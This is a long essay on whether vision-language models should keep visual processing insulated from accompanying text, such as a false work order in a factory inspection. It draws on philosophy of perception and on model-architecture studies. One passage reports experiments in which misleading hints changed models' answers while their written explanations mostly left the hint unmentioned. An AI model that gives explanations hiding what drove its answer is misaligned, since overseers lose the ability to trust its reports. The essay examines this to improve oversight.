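# Should AI perception be kept insulated from language context for reliable oversight?

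## What it means to insulate perception from language

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. An image usually comes with an instruction, a caption, or earlier conversation, and this accompanying text (the language context) can change the model's report about the image. Designers can allow this influence, or they can insulate the visual part of the system from the accompanying text. The choice matters most when someone has to rely on the report without looking at the image.

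Suppose a factory uses a vision-language model to inspect gearbox housings. The model receives a photograph of a housing with a missing retaining clip, along with a work order in which a technician has written that the clip is in place. The model answers that the clip is in place. A supervisor cannot distinguish this answer from the one the model would give for a sound housing. The answer is independent evidence if it came from the photograph, but if it came from the work order, it only repeats the technician's claim without an inspection. This failure is easy to miss because most work orders are true. A model that merely copied them would agree with the photographs nearly all the time and be wrong on exactly the units the inspection is meant to catch.

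The gearbox example is invented, but its elements are ordinary. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) list retrieved passages, captions, metadata and users' own descriptions as text that accompanies images in practice, and they found that such text can override what the image shows. Text can also have an effect before the model composes its answer. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found that a prompt can alter the model's internal representations of the image.

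### Modules and encapsulation

The terms for this problem come from an older dispute about the human mind. In the mid-twentieth century, Jerome Bruner and other psychologists of the "New Look" movement argued that a person's needs, expectations and beliefs shape perception, even at its lowest levels. In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) proposed a different account, based on special-purpose systems he called modules. He declined to define the word strictly and counted a system as modular if it had the relevant properties "to some interesting extent".

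The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine properties of a mental module, in Fodor's order. A module handles a restricted subject matter, such as colour or faces, and runs automatically whenever a suitable stimulus arrives. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. It is fast, finishing within about half a second, and informationally encapsulated. Its outputs are shallow, meaning roughly that vision may deliver "dog" but never "proton". It has a fixed neural architecture, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops in children at a characteristic pace.

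Insulating perception from language mainly means encapsulating it. A process is encapsulated when it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the system, such as beliefs or a conversation. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module can use that database and current sensory input, but at least some of the information elsewhere in the mind is unavailable to it. His model was the blink reflex. You may be certain that an old friend would never poke you in the eye, but you will still blink if the friend's finger comes at you fast enough, because the reflex has no access to what you know about your friend.

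Unlike blinking, perception requires inference. The eye receives much less information than a percept contains, so the visual system must use background information to infer the rest. Fodor complained that Bruner and his allies wrongly concluded from this that perception can use anything the perceiver knows. A perceptual system could instead use only a limited stock of background information, and Fodor defended this view.

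His shortest argument for it was the Müller-Lyer figure, which has two horizontal lines of the same length. One ends in ordinary arrowheads, whose fins fold back over the line, and the other ends in fins that splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer. It still looks longer after a person has measured both lines and is fully convinced that they are equal, and wanting the illusion to go away does not help. The process that produces the appearance of length makes no use of the person's knowledge that the lines are equal.

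That is what it means for a percept to resist knowledge, and it is useful. Someone who has measured the lines with the ruler can report how they look separately from how long they are. The supervisor at the factory would like the inspection model to do the same, describing how the photograph looks and separately giving a conclusion that takes the work order into account.

The figure supports a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw from it, though. Fodor himself concluded only that *some* perceptual processes are insensitive to *some* beliefs. And the encapsulated process in this example gets the answer wrong. The lines are equal and the viewer knows it, but the visual system still makes them look unequal. Encapsulation keeps out good information as well as bad, a tradeoff Fodor thought worthwhile for an animal that has to react quickly. In the factory example, it would shut out both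 the false note and a true note that the clip is black and sits in deep shadow.

A perceptual system can also be closed to one source of information and open to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the McGurk effect, in which people watch a speaker mouth the syllable "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da". Sight changes what they hear, but their beliefs may play no part, so hearing may be open to vision and closed to thought. The proposal to insulate a model's perception is similarly selective, since it would cut the visual process off from the language context but still let it use whatever is in its own database.

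### Cognitive penetration, and three things that resemble it

Philosophers call it cognitive penetration when what someone believes, wants or has been told changes what they perceive, while the stimulus and the direction of their attention stay the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a grey banana. Cognitive penetration occurs if the belief that bananas are yellow makes the banana look yellow to someone, but not if the banana looks grey and the person merely says "yellow".

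Definitions differ on whether a change in perception must be logically related to the belief that causes it, and this matters for machines. Stokes, in *Cognitive penetrability of perception*, requires only that a perceptual experience depend causally on a cognitive state, through a chain of events that stays inside the mind. He reports an awkward case that meets this definition, in which a student's belief that an exam is about to begin brings on a migraine, and the migraine tints everything red. The redness has nothing to do with what the student believes. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, would exclude the migraine because he requires the influence to be "semantically coherent", meaning that the change in perception bears some logical relation to the content of the belief. He also framed his definition in terms of the function that a system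 computes, so it applies to a vision-language model without assuming that the model has experiences, if the text in its context stands in for the beliefs. The coherence requirement distinguishes a false work order that moves the model's report towards its false content from a long, irrelevant one that might make the model worse at reading photographs in general, as a migraine might.

Moving one's eyes changes the input to vision, not how the visual system processes it, so it does not count as cognitive penetration. The psychologists Firestone and Scholl give the plainest case in *Cognition does not affect perception*: a person who wants to experience darkness can shut their eyes. Stokes's example is wanting to see his dog, knowing that it is in the corner, and looking there. Attention can also shift while the gaze stays fixed, and philosophers disagree about how to classify these covert shifts,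 because they are closely bound up with visual processing itself. A work order can similarly change what an inspection model looks at. If it leads the model to examine the left flange when the clip belongs on the right one, the model may accurately describe the wrong part.

Judgement is harder to separate out. Pylyshyn thought that beliefs could not affect early vision, the part of the visual system that computes shapes and surfaces. On his view, thought affects what people end up believing they saw mainly through attention, which acts before early vision, and judgement, which acts after it. Stokes retells a thought experiment in which two astronomers watch a sunrise. Tycho Brahe, who believes that the sun goes round the earth, reports that the sun is rising past a stationary horizon. Johannes Kepler, who believes that the earth goes round the sun, reports that the horizon is dropping away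 from a stationary sun. Their visual experiences may be identical. Fodor required the effect in any supposed case of penetration to be perceptual and not "postperceptual", since nobody doubts that beliefs influence the products of perception at some point.

Whether text alters a model's perception or only its later judgement matters to whoever has to repair the system. An engineer can try to recover a visual account that survives intact inside the model, but if the text has already altered that account, the missing clip may be lost for good. The distinction does not matter to someone reading a single answer, because a false report is false wherever the error entered. Stokes records a similar thought among some philosophers, who hold that theory-laden judgement is enough to spoil observation as neutral evidence even if experience itself is unaffected. Whether humans show true penetration or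 only shifts in judgement is an experimental question that researchers have long disputed.

The remaining source of confusion is learning. *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion* (McCauley and Henrich, 2006) separates effects that appear within a few seconds of gaining a new belief or experience from effects that emerge only over weeks or longer. Philosophers call these synchronic and diachronic penetration, but momentary and developmental influence are plainer names. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists even after a person measures the lines, which is evidence against momentary influence, but years of experience could still have produced the illusion in the first place. McCauley and Henrich thought that they had, at least in part. They relied on research from the 1960s across seventeen cultures, which found that susceptibility varied with people's visual surroundings during their first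 two decades, and that in some societies most people were virtually immune. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* recounts one popular explanation, that being in rooms full of right angles teaches people to see the fins as corners. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) has since challenged the claim that culture produces the illusion, and the matter is still in dispute. Although McCauley and Henrich thought experience contributed to the illusion, they knew of no evidence that a belief could weaken it immediately.

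Some learned changes in perception don't involve beliefs. Firestone and Scholl discuss an ambiguous picture in which one region has the outline of a woman in a skirt. Viewers tend to see the familiar outline as the figure and the rest as background. This tendency disappears when the picture is upside down, even for viewers who know what the inverted shape is. The tendency arises because experience has made the visual system more sensitive to certain contours, not because viewers know what the shape is.

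The two influences are unusually easy to distinguish in a vision-language model. Momentary influence comes from the text that accompanies the image, while developmental influence comes from training, which finished before the photograph was taken. A model trained on many pictures of complete gearboxes may have learned to expect clips on housings, and may report a missing clip as present even when no text mentions one. Removing the work order does not remove this learned expectation, a limit that Lai and Huang acknowledge in their own method of withholding text.

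### Robustness and auditability

Oversight here means that people or other systems check a model's claims about images. The checker may be the supervisor on duty, a second model that screens the first one's output, or an investigator who wants to know a year later why a faulty gearbox was shipped. Checkers need both robustness and auditability, which are easy to confuse. Robustness means that the report stays correct when the accompanying text is misleading. Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can check what the system perceived and how that led to its answer.

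*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) shows that text can change what a model reports about an image. The researchers gave models simple scenes of coloured polygons with multiple-choice questions, then added hints endorsing a wrong answer, either as marks on the image or as text. A second model judged whether each explanation mentioned the hint. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, correctly reported that an eight-sided polygon was purple. When the researchers added a false text hint and left the image unchanged, it reported red, and its written reasoning did not mention the hint.

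The informative comparison used 50 scenes that this model answered correctly without hints. When the image carried a misleading mark, the model chose the wrong colour that the mark indicated in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation did not mention the mark. When the researchers added a misleading text hint to the mark, wrong answers rose to 49, but those with no mention of the mark fell to 6. The model became less robust but apparently more open about its sources. The result was similar on 49 scenes where the researchers used a gentler wording, attributing the text hint to an earlier annotator who might be mistaken. Errors stayed at 43, while those with no mention of the mark fell from 39 to 5.

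The pattern is not universal. Three of the four models tested showed it on polygons, and on recoloured photographs all four made more errors and more silent errors. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a model can openly mention a hint and be misled by it. The mention has some value, since a supervisor who reads "the clip is in place, as the work order notes" has a reason to check. But it is weak evidence of what caused the answer. Of the 49 wrong answers given under both hints, 35 came with explanations that mentioned only the text, although the mark on the image had misled the model by itself in most of the scenes.

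Insulating a visual process from language does not by itself make it open to inspection. A model whose answers never changed with the work order would be robust, but a supervisor might still have no way to find out what it had detected in a given photograph. Fodor's modules have the same limitation. Encapsulation limits what flows into them, and their limited central accessibility restricts what flows out, so a person can report how the lines look but not the steps that made them look that way.

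There are three main positions on what designers should do. The first is to insulate perception, so that the visual part of the system describes the image without access to the language context. The second is to let language guide perception from the start, because the words can indicate what to look for and resolve ambiguities in the image. The third is to have the system commit to a description of the image, then read the context and weigh the two together.

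## Where language can reach the visual pathway of a model

A work order can mislead an inspection model only if its words can change something between the pixels and the written answer. In some designs the words cannot affect visual processing until a late stage, while in others they can affect it from the start. In many current models, the timing depends on whether the work order comes before or after the photograph in the input.

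### From pixels to a written answer

A vision-language model first cuts the image into patches, which are small squares of pixels. Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight model from Google, divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors. The encoder is a transformer, a network that uses attention to combine information from different positions, so the vector for the patch where the clip should be also reflects the metal around it. The model then pools the 4,096 vectors into 256 image tokens and passes them, with the text tokens, through a 34-layer language model, which writes the answer.

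Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this kind of pipeline as three equations (slightly simplified here):

V = E(x)

Z = P(V)

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

The encoder E maps the image x to patch vectors V. The projector P, a small network, maps each patch vector separately into the space the language model uses for words, which gives the image tokens Z. The language model f receives the image tokens and the embedded question q as one sequence and assigns a probability to each answer a. Neither E nor P takes text as input, so no wording of the question or the work order can change what they compute.

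The vectors already hold a good deal of information about the scene when they leave the projector. Lee and colleagues attached a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only the projector. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from internal vectors) could separate object patches from background patches at the projector's output with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers raised that score by at most 0.03. At least for this property, an auditor could examine how the model represents the image before any text can influence it.

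Image tokens gradually come to resemble text tokens as they pass through the language model. In GLM-5.2, the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 at the last layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The increase does not show that a particular text altered the image tokens, because they could become more like the language model's own format whatever the prompt contained.

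Text has its most obvious influence at the last stage, where the model reads the image tokens and composes an answer. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this stage in two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They showed each model a video with two descriptions, one correct and one slightly altered, and blocked attention from different parts of the prompt to the video. In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking attention from the instruction and both descriptions to the video lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on questions about causes and 11.75 points on questions about spatial relations. Blocking it from the response tokens changed accuracy by less than half a point on either. The visual evidence reached the answer mainly through the words of the candidate descriptions. A model may therefore miss an empty slot that its image tokens record correctly if the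 prompt says "the clip is in place".

### Designs that let text in earlier or later

The pipeline above belongs to a family that projects visual features into the language model's input. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) distinguishes this family from one that uses cross-attention, in which one stream of vectors looks up information in another. The best-known example of the cross-attention family is Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind, whose text positions look up the visual features through extra layers. Text can affect which features the model uses and how it interprets them, but the features themselves stay the same at every depth. Projection doesn't guarantee this, because the image tokens pass through the same layers as the words and change as they go.

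A third group of models has no separate vision encoder. They pass raw patches through a light projection, and a single network then processes pixels and words together from its first layer. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces this approach to Fuyu (2023) and EVE (2024), and extends it to several images and video. In these models, the early layers of the language model do the encoder's work. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched families of models with and without an encoder, and found that the image vectors diverged from their inputs much earlier in the language model when there was no encoder. They describe those early layers as an implicit visual encoding stage. If a technician's claim comes before the image, this stage can draw on the claim while it is still identifying shapes.

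Encoder-free models needed more computation than models with separate encoders to reach the same loss on data that mixed images and text, but the gap narrowed with scale. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that it would close at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training, roughly a thousandth of what recent flagship models use. They expect this to happen considerably later for captioning and for reading text in images, which depend more on detailed perception. Separate encoders remain common. The models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) use one, except for a "unified" model with 12 billion parameters. Separate encoders make it easy to keep text out of early vision, but developers use them to save training effort and may drop them for reasons unrelated to oversight.

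Some researchers have given the encoder itself a text input. In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) call this early fusion, as opposed to late fusion, which combines text with the image after it has been encoded. Their examples of early fusion are TIE, which injects a query's tokens into the image encoder, ELIP, which places text at the front of the encoder's input, and their own SteerViT, which inserts layers that let image patches attend to a prompt. FLAIR is an intermediate case because its encoder works without text, but a prompt then determines how the patch vectors are combined into a summary of the image.

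### A definition and a test

These differences fit into one definition. Let V now stand for the image, C for the language context, and h_s(V, C) for the vectors that represent the image at stage s of the model. The visual pathway is insulated at stage s if

h_s(V, C) = h_s(V, C′)

for a fixed image V and any two contexts C and C′. Replacing a true work order with a false one, or with a recipe for soup, must leave the vectors exactly as they were.

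This is stricter than some supervisors need. A designer might want the question "Is the clip present?", which is also text, to direct the visual processing, while keeping the technician's claim out. The same definition covers that case if the question stays fixed and only the rest of the context varies. A claim that a pathway is insulated should therefore specify which stage is insulated and from which text.

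Holding the image fixed also leaves out some routes that words can take. A sticker on the housing that reads "clip fitted" is part of V, and the encoder processes it with the rest of the photograph. Lee and colleagues used this route in training by rendering whole mathematics problems as pictures, so the model had to read them through its visual pathway. And if a model reads the work order and then chooses which part of a photograph to enlarge, the text changes V itself, much as a person's beliefs can change where they look.

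The definition suggests a test. Run the model on one photograph with a work order that says the clip is in place, and again with one that says it is missing. Record the image vectors at each stage, and for each patch compute a distance such as

D_s = 1 − cos(h_s(V, C), h_s(V, C′)).

Because this distance ignores a vector's length, a careful tester also checks the plain difference between the two vectors. Running the same context twice shows how much of the distance is numerical noise. The two work orders should have the same number of tokens, because a longer one shifts the position of every image token after it. The tester can also swap in irrelevant text of the same length, such as a soup recipe. If that moves the vectors as much as false claims do, the change is probably a general disturbance rather than the coherent influence that Pylyshyn required.

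A swap test can find a leak, but no finite number of swaps can prove that there isn't one. Checking the model's wiring can rule out a leak at the encoder. If the encoder has no text input, its output for a given image is the same in every language context, including those nobody has tried.

It can still fail two stages later. An attention layer updates the vector at position i roughly as

x_i → x_i + Σ_j a_ij W x_j,

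where W is a learned matrix and the weights a_ij set how much position i draws on each position j. The image vectors leave the encoder identical under both work orders, and they leave the projector identical too. In the first layer of the language model, the sum for an image token includes the tokens of any work order that came earlier in the sequence, and the two work orders contribute different vectors. The image tokens enter that layer the same and leave it different, and every later layer builds on the difference. A developer can truthfully say that the vision encoder receives no text, and the image tokens may still have absorbed the technician's claim before the model starts to write.

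Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model with a separate encoder. They compared the image tokens inside the language model with those from the same image shown alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 with the question after the image and 0.86 with the question before it, falling to 0.62 in the most affected patches. The first figure is below 1 because a system prompt preceded the image, unlike when the image was shown alone. The average drop due to the question is small, but an average over hundreds of patches could hide a large change in the few that cover a retaining clip, so an inspector should check those patches separately.

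A change in the vectors may also leave the answer unchanged. Gupta and Gandelsman copied internal states from runs with the image first into runs with the question first. Copying them in early layers had almost no effect on accuracy, while copying them within a narrow band of middle layers sharply restored it. So the first layer that fails the swap test may not be the layer where the failure reduces accuracy.

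Lee and colleagues showed that altering image tokens can make at least one large model misidentify an object. They took photographs of dogs and added a vector associated with the word "cat" to the image tokens covering the animal. In GLM-5.2, the score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, and the model still reported the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12. Adding the same vector to the question's tokens changed no answers. A supervisor would find this kind of error hardest to notice, because the model gets one object wrong in an otherwise accurate description. However, the researchers made the edit by hand, so the experiment does not show that a written claim would alter image tokens in a similar way. In three smaller models, the same procedure changed at most one answer in 12.

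### Masks and the order of tokens

Within the language model, a mask determines which positions may attend to which. The mask is usually causal, so each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) defines this mask so that the attention score s_ij between positions i and j keeps its normal value if j ≤ i and is −∞ otherwise, which gives a weight of zero.

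Suppose the input is

[earlier user claim][image tokens][question]

with 12 tokens of claim, 256 image tokens and 10 tokens of question. The image occupies positions 13 to 268. Under a causal mask, the image token at position 13 can attend to the whole claim and to itself, and the one at position 268 can attend to the claim and to the entire image. None of them can attend to the question, which starts at position 269. Changing the question leaves every image token exactly as it was at every layer, while changing the claim can alter all 256 from the first layer onwards.

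Many recent models relax the causal rule within the image, since a picture has no natural first or last patch. They let s_ij take its normal value if j ≤ i or if i and j both belong to the image. Image tokens can then attend to one another in both directions, but they still cannot attend to the question. A prefix mask removes the restriction from the whole input and keeps only the answer causal, so image tokens can attend to both the claim and the question.

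| Mask | Claim before the image | Other image tokens | Question after the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Can attend | Earlier ones only | Cannot attend |
| Causal, but open within the image | Can attend | All | Cannot attend |
| Prefix | Can attend | All | Can attend |

PaliGemma, a Google model from 2024, used a prefix mask so that its image tokens, which come before the prompt, could "lookahead" at the task (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024). Two alternatives, a mask that was causal over the prompt and one that was causal over both the prompt and the image, performed clearly worse. This is evidence that text-guided image tokens help, but the comparison does not isolate that effect. A causal mask on the prompt hides the prompt from the image tokens and also hides later words of the prompt from earlier ones, and either loss could have lowered the scores. The comparison also used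 a training run a tenth as long as the main one.

Most later designs have not followed PaliGemma. Gemma 3, which Google released in 2025, lets image tokens attend to one another but uses causal attention elsewhere, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The encoder-free models of Chen and colleagues do the same, while their encoder-based models and the language model in Qwen3-VL use causal attention throughout. T5Gemma 2 is an exception. Its developers rearranged the weights of Gemma 3 into a text-and-image encoder followed by a decoder, and the encoder processes the image tokens and the prompt together with attention in both directions. Both models use the same type of vision encoder and 256 image tokens, but a question placed after the image can alter those tokens in T5Gemma 2 and not in Gemma 3.

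In the more recent experiments, the masks differed only in whether image tokens could attend to one another. In *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), allowing this helped LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, segment objects. With two text-aligned encoders, its question answering stayed about as good on most benchmarks. Lee and colleagues varied both the mask and the position of the image in a model with 14 billion parameters. The four versions, each trained once, scored within a few points of one another. None of these experiments measured what is lost by hiding the question from the image tokens.

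Gupta and Gandelsman found that putting the question before the image lowered accuracy by 6 to 26 points in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Abhinandan and colleagues found the same effect in four of five models, and traced it in Qwen3-VL-8B to a stage after visual processing. When the question came first, hundreds of image tokens separated it from the answer, and the model barely used it when answering. Blocking the answer position's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last and had no effect when it came first.

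They then put the question both before and after the image, so that the image tokens could draw on the first copy and the answer could draw on the second. On NaturalBench, a set of adversarial questions about photographs, this scored 35.0 per cent, against 35.1 when the question came only after the image. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can tell apart captions that use the same words in a different order, it scored 37.5 per cent against 31.8. Letting the question reach the image tokens may therefore help with some tasks and make no difference to others, although having two copies of the question could itself have helped.

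The developers of most of these models recommend putting the image first. Under a causal mask, this order insulates the image tokens from all later text at every layer, with no extra mechanism. A work order pasted below the photograph cannot affect them. But a claim the technician made two messages ago comes before the new photograph, so the image tokens can attend to it. To prevent this, a designer has to move the photograph to the front, block the image tokens from attending to the claim, or process the photograph in a separate call.

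### What training leaves behind

The swap test changes the text while the model's weights stay fixed, so it measures only momentary influence. Language may already have shaped those weights during training. CLIP and SigLIP, two widely used vision encoders, learned by matching images with captions, and the SigLIP encoder inside PaliGemma had processed 40 billion pairs of images and texts before its developers attached it to a language model. Neither encoder takes text when it processes a new image. Ruthardt and colleagues confirmed this in an image-search task by supplying the name of a randomly chosen wrong object. The results for CLIP and SigLIP did not change, whereas FLAIR, which uses the prompt to summarise the image, lost 29.4 points. CLIP is therefore encapsulated in Fodor's sense, even though captions shaped what it learned.

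The omissions in captions can matter as much as their contents. Beyer and colleagues note that encoders trained by caption matching tend to be weak on spatial relations and object locations. They may well be weak on missing parts too, because captions seldom mention what is missing from a photograph.

Encoders can also learn from images alone, as DINOv2 and MAE did, though for some years these seemed a poor basis for answering questions in words. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report that visual representations learned without language now match those learned with it, a finding associated with 2025 work by Fan and colleagues on scaling up image-only training. Designers may therefore no longer have to accept worse vision to keep language out of an encoder's training. Such an encoder can still learn from photographs alone to expect clips.

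Attaching any of these encoders to a language model reintroduces language. During training, errors in the model's written answers produce gradients, which indicate how each weight should change, and these can flow back through the projector into the encoder. Freezing the encoder prevents them from changing its weights. The Gemma 4 developers froze their encoder during pre-training. Lee and colleagues froze both the encoder and the language model, but their projector still learned from written answers, so language still shaped one visual component.

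Beyer and colleagues trained every part of the model, but they raised the encoder's learning rate slowly so that early, poorly aligned gradients would not damage it. In their comparison, a frozen encoder did just as well after the model was fine-tuned for particular tasks. During pre-training, though, the trained encoder made the model better at predicting answers that required spatial understanding. Learning from language can evidently teach an encoder some of what caption matching leaves out.

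Encoder-free models depend on language the most, because they learn about images only what helps them predict text. Chen and colleagues computed the training error only on text tokens, so the image vectors received a learning signal only when text tokens attended to them. Early in training, the text tokens attended little to the image vectors, which improved slowly. Then the error dropped sharply, and at layer 12 of one model the share of attention going to the image rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

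In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described "knowledge insulation", a training method for robot models that take in images and instructions and output movements. It blocks gradients from the newly added part that generates movements, so that training this part does not overwrite what the vision-language model has already learned. This differs from the insulation defined above because it affects only training and does not change how information flows when the model is used. A robot model trained this way could therefore fail the swap test at every layer of its language model. Conversely, an encoder that passes the test perfectly may have learned everything from captions.

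## The case for insulating perception

Many vision encoders already process images without access to the language context, but mainly because this saves training effort. People who defended encapsulation in human vision valued it because a perceiver needs at least one source of information that can contradict what it expects or wants.

### Observation as a check on belief

Fodor thought the benefit of insulated perception to an animal was obvious: "Prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals." An animal that expects no predator, or badly wants there to be none, still has to see the one in front of it. Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, made a similar argument about science, in reply to philosophers such as Thomas Kuhn, Norwood Russell Hanson and Paul Churchland, who had argued that scientists' theories affect what they observe. He argued that scientists often see predictions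 fail, even those of theories they like a lot, which would be hard to explain if their theories determined what they saw.

One of Fodor's examples was the parser, the mental mechanism that works out which words and grammar a spoken sentence contains. A modular parser uses only the sound and a stored grammar of the language. He compared it with a parser that could draw on everything the listener knew. If a philosophy lecturer broke off to describe Piglet nudging Pooh, listeners with the second kind of parser would struggle to make out the sentence, because they would know how unlikely it was and would tend to hear what they expected.

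Observation also helps to settle disputes, because people can look at the same thing without sharing premises. To persuade someone by argument, you need premises they accept, and these are harder to find the more you disagree. Fodor calls observation theory-neutral if two perceivers with the same perceptual systems, given the same stimulation, generally observe the same things however much their theories differ.

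Fodor claimed this neutrality only for how things look. He held that perceptual systems offer hypotheses in a limited vocabulary, which probably includes "red" and excludes "proton", and that the mind then compares them with everything else it knows. This is why people who know the Müller-Lyer figure don't believe that the lines differ, even though the lines still look different. Fodor also accepted that observation can be mistaken and that training can shape it to some extent. *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (Churchland, 1988) questioned whether encapsulation makes perception neutral at all.

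The possibility of error only partly weakens the argument for insulation. Jenkin and Siegel (2015), in *Cognitive Penetrability*, point out that an encapsulated visual system could still malfunction and produce false percepts. Those percepts could still serve as a check on beliefs, because they would come from outside the perceiver's own thinking. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high can still show someone that they have gained weight when they were sure they hadn't.

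### Pylyshyn's impenetrable early vision

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor argued that perceptual systems in general are typically encapsulated. Pylyshyn later defended a more specific claim, that a large part of human vision is closed to belief, and he had a lot of contrary evidence to explain. A 1947 paper by Bruner had inspired about 300 experiments within a decade, all of which seemed to show beliefs and needs affecting perception. People needed a much longer look to recognise an anomalous playing card, such as a black ace of hearts, than a normal one. People shown a "B" with gaps in it, which could equally be a "13", tended to report a letter or a number depending on which they expected.

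Pylyshyn mostly accepted these results but attributed them to attention and later judgements, including those involved in recognising things, rather than to early vision. On this view, early vision in the playing-card experiment would produce the same shapes and surfaces for both cards, and the delay would arise when people tried to identify the odd one.

Like Fodor, Pylyshyn pointed out that illusions persist even when people know the truth. The Ames room is a distorted room that makes a person on one side look much bigger than a person on the other, even to someone who has built one. Pylyshyn contrasted this with tasks that depend on belief, such as solving a crossword or working out what caused a noise outside the window. In these tasks, new information changes people's answers in ways that make sense given that information.

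He also had to explain why vision seems so intelligent if it cannot use beliefs. He answered that the visual system applies built-in constraints, mainly about optics and geometry, to every scene. He added that many apparent effects of knowledge on vision come from within vision, when the interpretation of one part of a scene affects that of another. Burnston and Cohen, in *Perceptual Integration, Modularity, and Cognitive Penetration*, describe many such interactions. For example, a square crossing a striped background at constant speed seems to slow down when the contrast at its leading edge is low. They conclude that the brain doesn't extract motion in isolation from other visual features, but that perception as a whole may still be modular and closed to belief. An insulated vision encoder can similarly combine information from every patch of the image, as long as it uses none from the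 work order.

Pylyshyn's argument covers only early vision, and this limit matters for machines. *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), a commentary published with his article, makes this objection in its title. Early vision is at best one component of perception, and most theories of knowledge-based perception are about a different one. In Pylyshyn's own example, a viewer recognises a woman as Ms Jones. Early vision supplies a representation of her appearance, but judging that she is Ms Jones may depend on anything the viewer knows about her, including her habits and whereabouts.

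A supervisor needs more than early vision can provide. A description of the surfaces of a gearbox housing is of little use unless the system also recognises that one slot should contain a retaining clip. The proposal must therefore insulate recognition as well, which Pylyshyn thought was open to knowledge. But it shuts out much less knowledge than he had in mind, because the model can still use everything it learned about gearboxes in training and is denied only what someone has written about this particular gearbox. Pylyshyn's work gives the proposal partial support. If he is right, a visual system can compute a rich description of a scene without consulting beliefs, but it doesn't follow that recognition would work equally well under the same restriction.

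### The angry face

Fodor argued that encapsulated perception is useful. Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, asked what would follow if perception were sometimes not encapsulated. In her main example, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, this belief makes his face look angry to her. She takes his expression as further evidence and becomes more confident that he is angry.

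Siegel thinks something has gone wrong here, because Jill is doing what Siegel calls "checking your beliefs against your beliefs", although it seems to Jill that she is comparing her belief with the world. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle in which Jill tells Jack a rumour, Jack forgets where he heard it, and a little later he tells it to Jill. It would be silly for Jill to treat this as much of a confirmation, because Jack is only repeating what she told him.

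The example is a problem for dogmatism, a theory on which having a perceptual experience is enough to justify the matching belief unless the perceiver has some reason to distrust it. Jill has no such reason, since she may not know that her belief has affected what she sees. Dogmatism therefore implies that looking at Jack turns her unjustified belief into a justified one. James Pryor, who defended the theory, held that how an experience arises is a separate issue from which beliefs it justifies. On this view, Jill is like someone whom a random zap to the brain causes to see a red cube. That person is unlucky, but can still reasonably believe that there is a red cube. Siegel replies that many influences on perception are unlike a zap because we hold people responsible for them, as with a vain performer who sees approval on every neutral face in the audience.

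Siegel also considers a rule that people should not rely on an experience alone when it matches what they already believed. Triple-blind studies, in which the statistician does not know which hypothesis the data were collected to test, have a similar rationale. But the rule is too strict, because someone who expects chairs in a classroom and then sees them doesn't need to double-check. Jill's experience is a problem because it depends on her belief, and agreement between the two is a poor sign of such dependence. Likewise, the factory supervisor would not benefit from distrusting every visual report that agrees with the work order, because most work orders are accurate.

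The problem remains even when the belief is well founded. In another version of the example, Jack has left Jill an angry note, so she has good reason to think he is angry. Her belief again affects her vision, and his face would look angry to her whether his expression was angry or neutral. Siegel argues that seeing his face then gives her no independent support for the belief beyond what the note gave her. In the same way, an accurate work order can keep a visual report from adding independent evidence.

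### The reliabilist reply

In *Inferentialism and Cognitive Penetration of Perception*, the philosopher Jack Lyons agrees that Jill's belief is unjustified but gives a different explanation. As a reliabilist, he judges a way of forming beliefs by how well it produces true beliefs and avoids false ones. Jill would now see anger whether or not Jack was angry, which makes her a worse judge of his mood. According to Lyons, a belief's influence on perception is harmful exactly when it reduces reliability.

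Some influences on perception improve it. Lyons imagines a hiker who believes, for no good reason, that the woods are full of snakes. The belief primes the hiker's visual system to see through the snakes' camouflage, and the hiker spots real snakes that a companion misses, with no more false alarms than the companion has. Lyons thinks these sightings are good grounds for believing that snakes are there, even though an unjustified belief helped to produce them.

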